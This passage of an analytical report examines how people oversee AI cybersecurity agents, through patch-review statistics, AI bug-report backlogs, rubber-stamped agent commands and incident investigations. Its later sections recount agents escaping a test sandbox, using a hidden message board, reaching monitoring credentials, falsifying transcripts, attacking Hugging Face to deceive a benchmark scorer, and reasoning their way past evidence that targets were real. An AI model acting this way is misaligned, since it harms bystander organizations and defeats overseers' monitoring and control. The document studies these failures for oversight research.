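None of the four studies systematically tested whether such statements gave the real reasons for the agents' actions. The timelines in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* come closest, but they compare a defender's actions with their effects, not with its stated reasons. As with the exchange of 2016, researchers would have to rerun the match without the supposed cause, which here is the fact that the agent cites. They would need several runs, because these agents behave differently from run to run even under the same conditions.

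Logs already help researchers check how an agent got its result. In one exercise without a defender, an attacking team appeared to have captured 19 of 27 flags. The researchers found in the logs that it had looked up published solutions, and they accepted only 14 of the flags as legitimate. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) warns that developers also train agents on logs selected only because they ended in a captured flag, without anyone examining the method used. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) separates attempted from verified progress by crediting a step only when the evidence meets a set condition, although the judge is a language model.

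Long sessions make an agent's behaviour harder to interpret. After about eight hours, CAI had to condense the earlier conversation to fit within the model's context limit, and it sometimes discarded passwords and findings. The agent then searched the same machines again. An observer could mistake this for a change of plan, when the agent had lost information from earlier in the session.

Even a complete log is hard to review because it contains so much. In one set of tests from the January study, advised attackers used about 45 tools a minute. Security experts in the same study took 30 to 90 minutes per log to draw attack graphs for five other exercises. Language models did this in under a minute and found 70 to 90 per cent of the main steps, but tended to miss finer details. An overseer could use a model's graph to decide where to look, but would still need the original log to settle what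 happened.

In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (October 2026), coding agents write programs that attack or defend simulated robots, and the test system checks and freezes the programs before each match. No language model runs during play, which largely avoids the problem of interpreting an agent during a match. Independent referees judge the outcome from the simulator's own data, and the agents study the results and their opponents' code before writing the next version.

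With this arrangement, a person could inspect both programs before they ran and wouldn't need to trust an agent's account of its moves. The programs can still react in ways their code provides for, but the agents can't invent a new response during a match. They adapt between matches, when people could take as long as they needed to review the changes.

### Long conflicts, third parties and unknown opponents

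The longest of these matches lasted half a day. An intruder on a real network may wait for weeks, and a defender has to keep the network usable throughout. The matches also caused no lasting damage, and the researchers stopped some of them when the attacker stopped making progress. The matches therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent would keep to its limits, or whether its owner would keep watching it, over a long conflict.

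No third party had anything at stake. In some contests an automatic checker took the place of customers, but there were no neighbouring companies to harm and no other intruders to blame. Each defender had only one opponent, so when it detected an attack it already knew who was responsible and did not risk striking back at the wrong party. The experiments could include this risk by adding a bystander whose machine an attacker could use as cover.

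It is also unclear how well these agents would do against unknown opponents, since they faced only a few models, often a copy of their own. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained agents to attack language models, and those that trained against an unchanging defender did better against that defender and worse against others. In *Trident* (2026), automated defenders of simulated networks similarly did far worse against a new, adaptive attacker than against the standard scripted ones.

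Human attackers are less predictable than scripts, but contests with them can be hard to interpret too. In February 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in an eight-hour student competition in which live attackers tried to break into each team's network. Claude came 10th of 28, but the attackers had targeted it less aggressively than they targeted the human teams.

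## How much of the machines' work people can check

In most of the contests and matches so far, software decided whether a patch had worked. In their study of the AI Cyber Challenge, Zhang and colleagues also had people read the patches. The patches came from MultiRetrieval and Claude Code, two agents they tried on the contest's 63 planted flaws after the event. Automatic tests first checked that the patched program built, no longer crashed on the input that had crashed it before, and still performed its ordinary functions. Two reviewers then independently read the patches that passed.

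| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed every test | Right, on reading | Wrong, on reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 | 20 (37.7%) |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 31 | 26 (45.6%) |

Together the two agents had 110 apparent successes, and 46 of them (42 per cent) were wrong.

Some of the wrong patches hid a symptom without fixing its cause. For example, a program that follows links between the parts of a document will loop forever if the last part links back to the first. An agent can stop this by making the program give up after 10,000 steps. The patch passes because the test document no longer hangs the program. But the program still cannot detect circular links, and it now also gives up on legitimate documents with more than 10,000 parts. Zhang and colleagues found that fixed limits like this were a common mistake in patches for endless loops.

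Other patches removed the flaw but damaged something else. One patch for an image library left the wrong colours along the edges of pictures. Another stopped a crash by deleting the line that released some memory, so the program slowly used more and more of it. Automatic tests catch mistakes like these only if someone has thought to test for them.

It is unclear how many of the finalists' 43 repairs would survive the same reading. Zhang and colleagues write that most finalists produced wrong patches less often than the two agents, but the accuracy figures they cite come from the contest's scoring. They say this scoring relied on tests, though stricter ones, and also marked down redundant patches, so the two sets of figures measure different things.

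### Forty-four minutes a patch

Two reviewers spent a total of two person-weeks on the reading. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 hours for 110 results, or about 44 minutes each. The time per patch may have been shorter, because the 110 appears to count flaws, not patches. Subtracting the 20 wrong results from Claude Code's 53 leaves exactly the 33 flaws it repaired. Each agent had three runs at every flaw, so if the reviewers read a patch from every run, they read up to 330 patches, at about 15 minutes each.

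The work grows in proportion to the number of patches. At 44 minutes each and eight hours a day, the staffing would be:

| Patches a day | Hours of review | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 100 | 73 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 727 | 91 |

The seven finalists submitted 202 patches that counted towards their accuracy. Reading all of them at this rate would have taken 147 hours, slightly longer than the contest itself. One reviewer working normal days would have needed more than three weeks.

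These estimates could be too high or too low. Using one reader per patch would halve the work but miss more mistakes. But the reviewers knew what each flaw was, had an input that triggered it, and could often compare two agents' answers to the same problem. Patches for unfamiliar programs, or from an opponent trying to hide something from the reader, would probably take longer to check.

By comparison, both agents' use of language models cost only $341 in total. In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) quoted figures from the company Contrast Security that show a similar imbalance. An AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reading them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, not including the cost of fixing anything.

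### What became of the contest's real flaws

The finalists' systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, and these went to the people who maintain the affected programs. The non-profit Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) managed the process and chose the security firm Ada Logics to check each finding first. In OSTIF's account, *Hack to the Future*, Woeste reports that the engineers reproduced all 27 candidate flaws.

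That is the third published count, after the 18 that DARPA announced and the 25 that Zhang and colleagues listed.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 18 | Flaws announced with the winners: 6 in C programs and 12 in Java programs |
| 25 | Distinct flaws in the later study: 10 in C and 15 in Java, across ten projects |
| 27 | Candidate issues that the engineers reproduced before disclosure |

None of the three sources explains why its figure differs from the others. The 18 was probably preliminary, since DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* promised more information once disclosure was complete. The 27 were candidates, and two of them may have been treated as duplicates to give 25, but that is a guess. The best description is that the systems found about 25 real bugs. None of the three figures is a count of security flaws that maintainers accepted.

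That number must be lower, although Woeste doesn't give it. Some findings fell outside a project's threat model, its statement of which dangers it tries to protect against. Apache POI, for example, tells users to expect any type of exception (a Java program's signal that something has gone wrong) when it processes a document, so an input that causes one isn't a security flaw by the project's standards. Maintainers had fixed other bugs before the engineers reproduced them. Woeste suggests this was because the teams had already given the projects their fuzzing harnesses, which then found the same bugs. A public fuzzing service had already found another issue, but the project had not fixed it.

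Comparing the lists gives a rough idea of how many findings might have been excluded. Woeste names six affected projects, which account for only 10 of the 25 flaws listed by Zhang and colleagues. Of the other 15, nine were in PDFBox, four in POI, and one each in systemd and Wireshark. If Woeste named only the projects where a finding mattered for security, as many as 15 flaws did not qualify. POI's rule would explain some of these, and DARPA's presentation marks a systemd flaw as a "replay", perhaps the one that DARPA says maintainers had found and patched in parallel. But Woeste's list may be incomplete.

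By DARPA's count, the systems wrote patches for 11 of the real flaws, all in Java. By the later count, they wrote patches for 12. Maintainers received some of these patches with the reports.

Several teams went on searching after the final. DARPA offered the finalists $1.4 million for using their systems on important software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Woeste gives outcomes for two of the teams, which may overlap with that total:

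| Team | Reported | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 43 | 36 |
| Team Atlanta | 25 | 17 | 9 |

Maintainers had therefore confirmed a little over two-thirds of each team's findings. The rest could be mistakes or reports that nobody had yet assessed.

### Better reports, longer hours

Curl, the download tool behind five of the contest's challenges, is one of the best-documented cases of how such reports affect a project. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, stopped paying rewards for security reports in February 2026 after the project received a large number written by AI. One report he used as an example in his October talk described a function that did not exist and a crash that never happened.

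The quality of the reports then improved sharply. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April false reports were no longer a problem. Almost every report now involved AI, and curl's developers confirmed 15 or 16 per cent as vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than before AI. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. By late May the project was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Willison (2026). Stenberg was working more than ever before.

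Better reports can increase the workload because they take longer to assess. Stenberg said in the October talk that each report takes hours to days. Fixing a flaw is usually quick once the developers have confirmed it. At one report a day, they would spend 28 hours a week reading if each report took four hours, or 56 if each took a full working day. At the April confirmation rate, the developers read six or seven reports for every vulnerability they confirm.

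Many of the remaining reports are still useful. About 43 per cent of curl's reports earlier in 2026 described an ordinary bug that was not a security risk. A tool called OSS-Scanner produced 45 findings about curl, which Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, sorted as follows:

- 5 vulnerabilities
- 36 ordinary bugs
- 3 that were not bugs
- 1 that was completely wrong

The last one recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have created the flaw it warned about. An automated system that applied every recommendation would have made that part of curl less secure.

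Human experts working with AI can produce lists like this too. An engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl and reported 22 issues. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, wrote that the project was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability so far. By then, curl had 18 vulnerabilities to announce with its next release, up from 13 a week earlier.

Curl is unusually well run and closely watched, so its figures may not be typical. But Stenberg's talk lists 27 other projects under similar pressure, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. A Linux Foundation survey found that low-quality AI contributions affect large projects most and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

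### Thirty-eight thousand candidates

The largest published backlog belongs to Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws. It pays six outside security firms to reproduce findings, judge how serious they are and write reports. The figures that Anthropic (2026) gave for 2 November were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
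| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

People had reviewed about 17 per cent of the candidates, and maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the 5,087 reported. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. If the firms did all this reviewing in the seven months after the programme's April launch, they would need almost three more years at the same pace to finish the present list, even if Claude found nothing new.

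The list of candidates is growing much faster than the number of patches. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 26,153 candidates and 421 patched findings in late summer. Over roughly the next two months, Anthropic added almost 12,000 candidates and 208 patches, or about 57 candidates for each patch. Some patches are missing from the total because maintainers don't always announce them, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it.

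Reviewing faster would not be enough either. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. The update gives two weeks as the average time to patch a serious flaw. Presumably that average covers only the flaws already patched, which were 75 of the 530 serious ones Anthropic had reported, and so leaves out the slower cases.

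Anthropic's 94 per cent validity rate is so much higher than curl's 15 per cent probably mostly because the definitions of "valid" differ. The outside firms count a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer will never fix it. Curl's figure covers only vulnerabilities. Of OSS-Scanner's 45 findings about curl, 41 (91 per cent) were valid by the looser definition, but only 11 per cent were by the stricter one. An overseer who saw only the 91 per cent figure would greatly overestimate how much useful security work the maintainers got.

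Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, and is sceptical of even the looser rate. At the time, Anthropic's public ledger listed 245 withdrawn findings and 202 fixed ones. That is a reason to ask questions, but the withdrawn findings weren't necessarily false, because Anthropic may have withdrawn them for other reasons.

Other programmes have people do more work before a report reaches the maintainer. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. In a partnership with OpenAI, Trail of Bits cleared dozens of engineers' schedules to check findings and work with maintainers. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) lists 64 proposed code changes and 51 reported issues across 19 projects in the first week.

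Trail of Bits' *Issues found* gives a running total of 2,036 potential bugs reported, with 213 fixes awaiting a decision. Maintainers had accepted fixes for another 466, or 23 per cent of the total, compared with 12 per cent for Anthropic's programme. Supplying a fix with the report may explain the difference, though the two programmes cover different projects and may differ in their mix of serious and minor bugs. The checking in these programmes still takes skilled people, but they work for someone other than the maintainer.

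### Twenty-three seconds

A person working alongside an agent during a contest has to decide quickly, unlike a maintainer, who can let a report wait. Tang, Janis and colleagues studied this in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), at a 24-hour university contest in which contestants solved separate puzzles. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study. The researchers gave them a chat assistant based on Claude models and analysed 2,299 messages from 38 of them.

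Before the contest, most participants said they would want to understand a command before running it. But the median time between the assistant suggesting a command or piece of code and the participant pasting back the result was 23 seconds, including the time to run it. Participants rejected fewer than 1 per cent of the suggestions. The contest's author, who reviewed some of the logs, thought that some players had become little more than an interface between the assistant and the computer.

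This is good evidence that people will approve an agent's actions without much scrutiny, even after saying they won't, but weaker evidence that they were wrong to do so. Some commands are easy to understand in a few seconds, and a bad one in a practice contest usually wastes only time. More than half of the participants rated themselves as novices or below in the contest's subjects. Experienced staff working on a hospital's network might be more careful, but the study doesn't test that.

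Tang and colleagues also ran autonomous agents on the same 17 puzzles. The best agent, which used a model also available to the participants, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough to have placed second among the human teams. Its run took about four hours and cost less than $100. The researchers conclude that poor instructions and missing context from the human players often limited the joint result more than the model's reasoning did.

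The records of individual players partly support this. Those with more experience of AI succeeded in 62 per cent of their tasks, compared with 27 per cent for the less experienced. Players who kept asking the assistant to solve the whole puzzle again succeeded in only 13 per cent. But the players' results are not directly comparable with those of the autonomous agents, which could run commands themselves and had up to three attempts at each puzzle. The players had to copy text between a chat window and a computer, which may explain some of the apparent human bottleneck.

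The strongest players also gave the assistant hypotheses and relevant details it lacked, such as one team's remark that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. Human teams did better than the agents at reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). So removing the person would not always have improved the result, though it often might have when the person was inattentive.

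Tang and colleagues did not study missed alarms, which are the main worry when someone watches an automated defence. The volume of alerts alone makes missed alarms likely. The monitoring system on the healthcare and government network raised 4,157 alerts in 32 minutes, and at 23 seconds per alert, fifty people would have had to read continuously to keep up.

### Samples, summaries and rules

A common reply is that nobody needs to check every act. Just as a manager doesn't reread every letter an office sends, overseers of machines could read a sample, rely on summaries or set rules for the software to apply.

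Sampling works well for estimating how often a system goes wrong. If a reviewer reads *n* acts chosen at random and finds no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. A clean sample of 300 suggests a rate below 1 per cent. Reading 300 patches at 44 minutes each would take 220 hours, which is feasible. But if the system makes 100,000 changes, a rate just under 1 per cent still allows almost 1,000 bad ones, and the sample doesn't reveal which they are. Those errors may be tolerable if they are minor bugs, but sampling is a poor safeguard against a single act that shuts down a hospital.

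The sample also has to be random. Outside firms reviewed 6,376 findings for Anthropic, which is the closest example here to a large test of sampling, but they gave priority to the findings that looked most serious. They judged 94 per cent valid, a rate that may not hold for the other 31,590. Even if it did, about 1,800 of those would be false, and someone would still have to identify which ones.

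Reviewers who choose findings by seriousness rely on the severity rating that Claude gives each one. People who checked these ratings often disagreed with them. In Anthropic's May figures, reviewers confirmed that only 62 per cent of the findings Claude had rated high or critical belonged in those categories. Garrity found that, among findings maintainers had also assessed, Claude had put 91.5 per cent in the top two categories and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Overrated findings waste reviewers' time, but underrated ones are more dangerous because reviewers who start at the top of the list may never reach them. Neither comparison measures how many findings Claude underrated.

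The most direct test of rules comes from the patches that Zhang and colleagues checked. People had decided in advance what a good patch must do, and software applied those requirements to every patch. Forty-two per cent of the results that passed were still wrong. Stricter rules may do better. Shellphish's system ran each patched program on new inputs for five minutes before submitting the patch, and all 11 of its counted patches scored as correct. But Zhang and colleagues warn that this was partly because of which flaws the system happened to patch.

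Woeste also suggests that systems should check their findings against a project's own documentation before reporting them. POI's one sentence about exceptions could have settled several of the contest's findings without anyone reading each one. It is unclear whether software can apply such rules reliably. In a small test of machine judgement at the 2025 final, the systems received 13 bug reports, eight valid and five invalid. The two systems that relied mainly on a language model's verdict and answered most of the reports got 10 and 9 right, compared with the 8 they would have got by calling every report valid.

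## Incidents on real networks: detection, logs and attribution

No neutral party records both sides of a break-in on a real network. One of the best-documented break-ins by AI agents happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face has published an account, as have the company that ran the agents and a team of outside researchers. Each had records that the others lacked.

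### What the victim could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack run entirely by an autonomous system, which stole credentials and moved through several internal networks over a weekend. A language model that sorts the company's security alerts helped expose the attack by connecting several of them. Hugging Face cut the intruder off on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later, when it did not yet know who was responsible or which model the attacker had used.

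The agents had been working from a machine that belonged to a customer of a cloud provider, and much of what Hugging Face learned came from that machine. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints a passage in which the company explains that it retrieved some of the agents' logs from there while stopping the intrusion. Hugging Face matched these with its own logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

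That is an average of fewer than three actions a minute. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 actions for 11 July, the busiest day, or one every 11 seconds. The true rate was probably higher because the recovered logs were incomplete. Speed was only part of the difficulty. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying thousands of failed attempts hid the successful route. According to SANS's *SEC536*, a page from a security training company, the agents had also filled the logs with their own commentary and with test code that looked like malicious software.

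Hugging Face's two accounts of the detection differ. In its July disclosure, the company said it exposed the attack by correlating signals. But according to noze, it conceded in a later timeline that several security tools had raised alerts that nobody put together while the attack was running. The accounts can both be true if the alerts were connected late, and the dates suggest that they were. The agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server on Saturday afternoon, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. The company cut them off on Monday. A person who had understood the first alerts on Saturday might have had several hours to limit the damage. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

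Commercial AI models then refused to analyse the logs for the investigators. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), on its own computers. The company says the analysis took hours, when such work would usually take days. The number of actions is a count from logs, but the time saved is only the company's estimate.

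### What the operator had noticed

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The agents had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the internet. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, shows how much each company knew during the incident.

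| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave each other notes on an internal server, and a team notices some of this | |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the agents, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over the server, and shut it down | |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | |
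| 11–13 July | Does not know that its agents are attacking Hugging Face | Agents break in, and the security team cuts them off |
| 16 July | | Announces the break-in, with the attacker unknown |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | Receives an alert about agents in its own network | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Confirms that it had already replaced two of them |

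The decision of 27 June was a test of human-on-the-loop oversight. A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the people who investigated it had the power to stop the run. They discovered that the agents were using the server as a message board but let the run continue, and the attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. Oversight failed because the responders misjudged how serious the behaviour was and their discovery did not reach the right people, not because of speed. OpenAI writes that on 5 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not appreciate that the message board existed.

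OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Their importance is easier to see in hindsight, since the agents had not yet broken into another company. But by 5 July the responders knew that agents had gained administrator access to an internal server. They removed the login that all the agents had shared and blocked the known routes. Tests resumed two days later, and the agents found another flaw in the same software.

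The agents also reached the systems OpenAI would use to watch them. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's network, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An operator's logs are usually the best record of what an agent did, but they are less trustworthy once the agent has this kind of access.

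### Tracing the attack to OpenAI

The 19 July alert concerned OpenAI's own network and had no known link to Hugging Face at first. While investigating it, OpenAI found an account on an outside storage service where the agents had kept files. These included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

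The server name alone would have been weak evidence. An attacker could have planted it, or OpenAI could have been another victim whose machine the attacker was using. The matching credentials were stronger evidence, because Hugging Face knew which ones its attacker had taken and OpenAI had found them among its own agents' files. OpenAI could then confirm the link from its records of the agents' actions.

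This attribution depended on OpenAI coming forward, and a hostile operator would not have called the victim to compare credentials. Both companies also relied on files the agents had left on outside systems. OpenAI used those in the storage account, and Hugging Face used those on the cloud customer's machine. The investigation would have been harder if the agents had deleted their files from either place.

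An automatic counterattack would have been risky because the intrusion appeared to come from the cloud customer's machine, and that customer was another victim. If Hugging Face had programmed its defences to disable the apparent source of an attack, they would have harmed the customer and left OpenAI's agents running.

Schneier thinks the same incident would have caused an international crisis if the model had been a Chinese company's. This is speculation, but the facts available between 16 and 20 July were reasonably consistent with a deliberate foreign attack. Hugging Face could see a broad and persistent campaign that stole credentials and data, but it could not have known that the operator was unaware of the campaign.

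### Seven hundred agents behind one intruder

Hugging Face's timeline calls the intruder "the agent", but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 agents had taken part. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them the contents of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before acting. Roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, none of which Hugging Face could have seen.

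With these records, the researchers could attribute many acts to individual agents. One agent found the exposed credentials and later found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data. Another repeated the method and posted it for the others, and hundreds then joined in. A third was the first to run its own commands on the servers. A fourth had spent the preceding days assigning hundreds of tasks in the larger project from which the attack grew. However, the records don't identify any one agent as the cause of the attack.

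The number of actions that Hugging Face reconstructed fell by half from 11 to 12 July. The transcripts also show that a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped running around the start of 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why they stopped. A victim with only its own logs could easily have credited its defences for the drop. Hugging Face did end the intrusion on 13 July, but most of the activity was already over by then.

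The researchers' evidence had weaknesses of its own:

- They estimate that they had slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.
- At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained entries that the agents had falsified. All those found were small and obvious tests, but subtler ones could have escaped notice.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough access to alter it. The researchers think significant changes unlikely but cannot rule them out.

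The researchers also had more to read than they could get through in their six days at OpenAI's offices. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. A person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens, so 1,300 transcripts of that length would take more than 30 years of full-time work. The researchers delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that took them some time to notice. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. Wijk and colleagues write that they also could not rule out that the model had deliberately deceived them, though they saw no specific case of it.

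### A motive missing from the victim's logs

The only Hugging Face customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain benchmark problems and solutions. The company therefore believed the agents were trying to cheat by stealing the answers, and OpenAI's first announcement gave the same explanation.

The transcripts point to a different motive. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the answers themselves, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. Hugging Face's logs could not have revealed the false belief that helped to cause the attack.

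This account relies on the agents' written reasoning, which may omit or misrepresent why they acted. It is still fairly convincing because it fits their earlier behavior. For days before the attack, they had been trying to make their solutions look legitimate, even by tampering with the records of their own actions. They showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, which they seem to have assumed the scorer would not read.

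The agents' written reasoning also makes it unlikely that they attacked because they didn't know the rules. Their instructions told them to exploit only a specified flaw, and many recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. The researchers think these agents joined anyway because the attack might help all of them deceive the scorer, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. OpenAI had trained some agents to collaborate, which may have contributed, but the researchers did not investigate the training.

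### Break-ins that nobody noticed for months

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began on 23 July, searched 141,006 test runs and had identified three incidents by the next day. In each, a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems during a capture-the-flag exercise. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left internet access available.

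The earliest of these incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organizations, and neither had detected anything. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It had gone unnoticed for at least six months.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This result is more reassuring about incidents that left obvious traces than about subtle ones, because the review depended on a model's judgement.

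Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of activity, recorded in transcripts, so the models had not worked too fast for anyone to notice. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the exercises, was watching closely enough. Anthropic says live monitoring, a more thorough review of the logs or a check of the internet connections beforehand could have helped.

Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing before release. Anthropic's cases are more useful for studying motive because the company has published its analysis of the models' reasoning.

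### Testing the models' stated reasons

The three models in the incidents that Anthropic studied most closely gave different explanations for attacking real systems.

| Model | Whom it attacked | What it wrote about the target | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A company with the same name as the fictional target | The company was real but part of the exercise | Continued |
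| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company that had run its malicious software package | The internet was simulated | Continued |
| Internal research model | A company it found after scanning about 9,000 targets | The target was simulated, then real | Stopped |

In July, Anthropic largely accepted these explanations. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (the effort to make models behave as their developers intend), reasoning that the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said.

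It changed its view partly because of an experiment that earlier studies of contests and matches did not include. Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, changed the evidence it was given and checked whether it acted differently.

Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier conversation were much more likely to recognize the systems as real. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that allowed it to continue.

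Opus 4.7's explanation had better support. The model had assumed that it was allowed to attack the company, and it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it was not. Its attacks were still reckless, because it had almost never questioned the assumption. The research model may have stopped partly by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

These experiments are good evidence about what influenced the models at particular points, though they can't reproduce everything that led up to the attacks. The models' developer ran them, and it had the transcripts and the ability to rerun the models. A victim has neither, so it could not have tested Mythos 5's explanation even if it had obtained the model's reasoning.

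A model's stated reasons can also mislead automated monitors. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the three incidents, one type that reads a model's reasoning caught two but missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

### Rented and open models

In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the company that developed the model was also running it, so its logs contained the instructions, the reasoning and the commands. When someone else runs the model, this record is split between different parties.

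| Arrangement | Developer's records | Operator's records | Victim's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs its own model | Instructions, reasoning and commands | The same, because it is the operator | Traffic and damage |
| An operator rents the model | Requests, replies and account details, if it keeps them | The purpose of the attack and the activity of its other software | Traffic and damage |
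| An operator runs an open model | None of the operator's activity | Everything on the attacking side | Traffic and damage |

Identifying the model therefore does not by itself identify the attacker. OpenAI also sells access to GPT-5.6 Sol. If Hugging Face had recognized that model from the style of the attack, its suspects would have included OpenAI and all of OpenAI's customers. To narrow them down, it would have needed OpenAI to search its records.

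A developer's account records and conversations from a rented model can still be useful, because one customer may attack many victims who each see only their own part. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group linked to China. The group had used Claude Code to investigate and break into a list of about 30 targets, according to a wiki entry, *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*. Such records can connect the targets, but they don't necessarily show who is paying the customer or what the customer does with the stolen data, so linking an attack to a government requires other evidence.

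An attacker can reduce what any single developer sees by using several models. In a campaign of about seven weeks against nine Mexican government targets, one operator used two AI platforms, so each platform's owner could have had only part of the conversation. The security company Gambit Security disclosed the campaign after recovering the attacker's materials, which are the best source on the operator's side but are rarely available. This account comes from a second-hand summary, so its details carry less weight than the accounts of the companies involved in the July incidents.

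The developer of an open model may have no record of an attacker's use of it. Hugging Face chose GLM-5.2 for its investigation partly because no data had to leave its own computers. If an attacker ran an open model on computers they controlled, the developer would have no logs to search and no account to close. The victim would have to rely on traditional evidence, such as reused servers, accounts and credentials, or on capturing one of the attacker's machines.

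### Automatic defences in the real incidents

Hugging Face used AI first to sort alerts and later to study the logs. OpenAI's announcement credits Hugging Face's security team and agents with stopping the attack, but by noze's account it was the security team that cut the network access. This was a fast, machine-assisted investigation rather than an automatic defence that responds to an attacker's moves by itself.

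The Mythos 5 incident came somewhat closer to an exchange between machines. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it.

One of the 15 was a security company's automatic scanner, which installed new packages to check them for malicious code. The package stole credentials from the scanner, and Mythos 5 used them to enter more of the company's systems. The model hadn't known the company existed. It had noticed scanners installing its package, but mistook them for scripted characters in the exercise.

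The defensive scanner became a way in, and the harm spread to a bystander within an hour. The incident is evidence that automatic systems can harm third parties that no one chose as targets. It wasn't escalation in the sense of one side answering another, since the company had made no move against the model. PyPI's removal of the package worked, but it came too late for those 15 systems and did nothing about credentials the model had already stolen.

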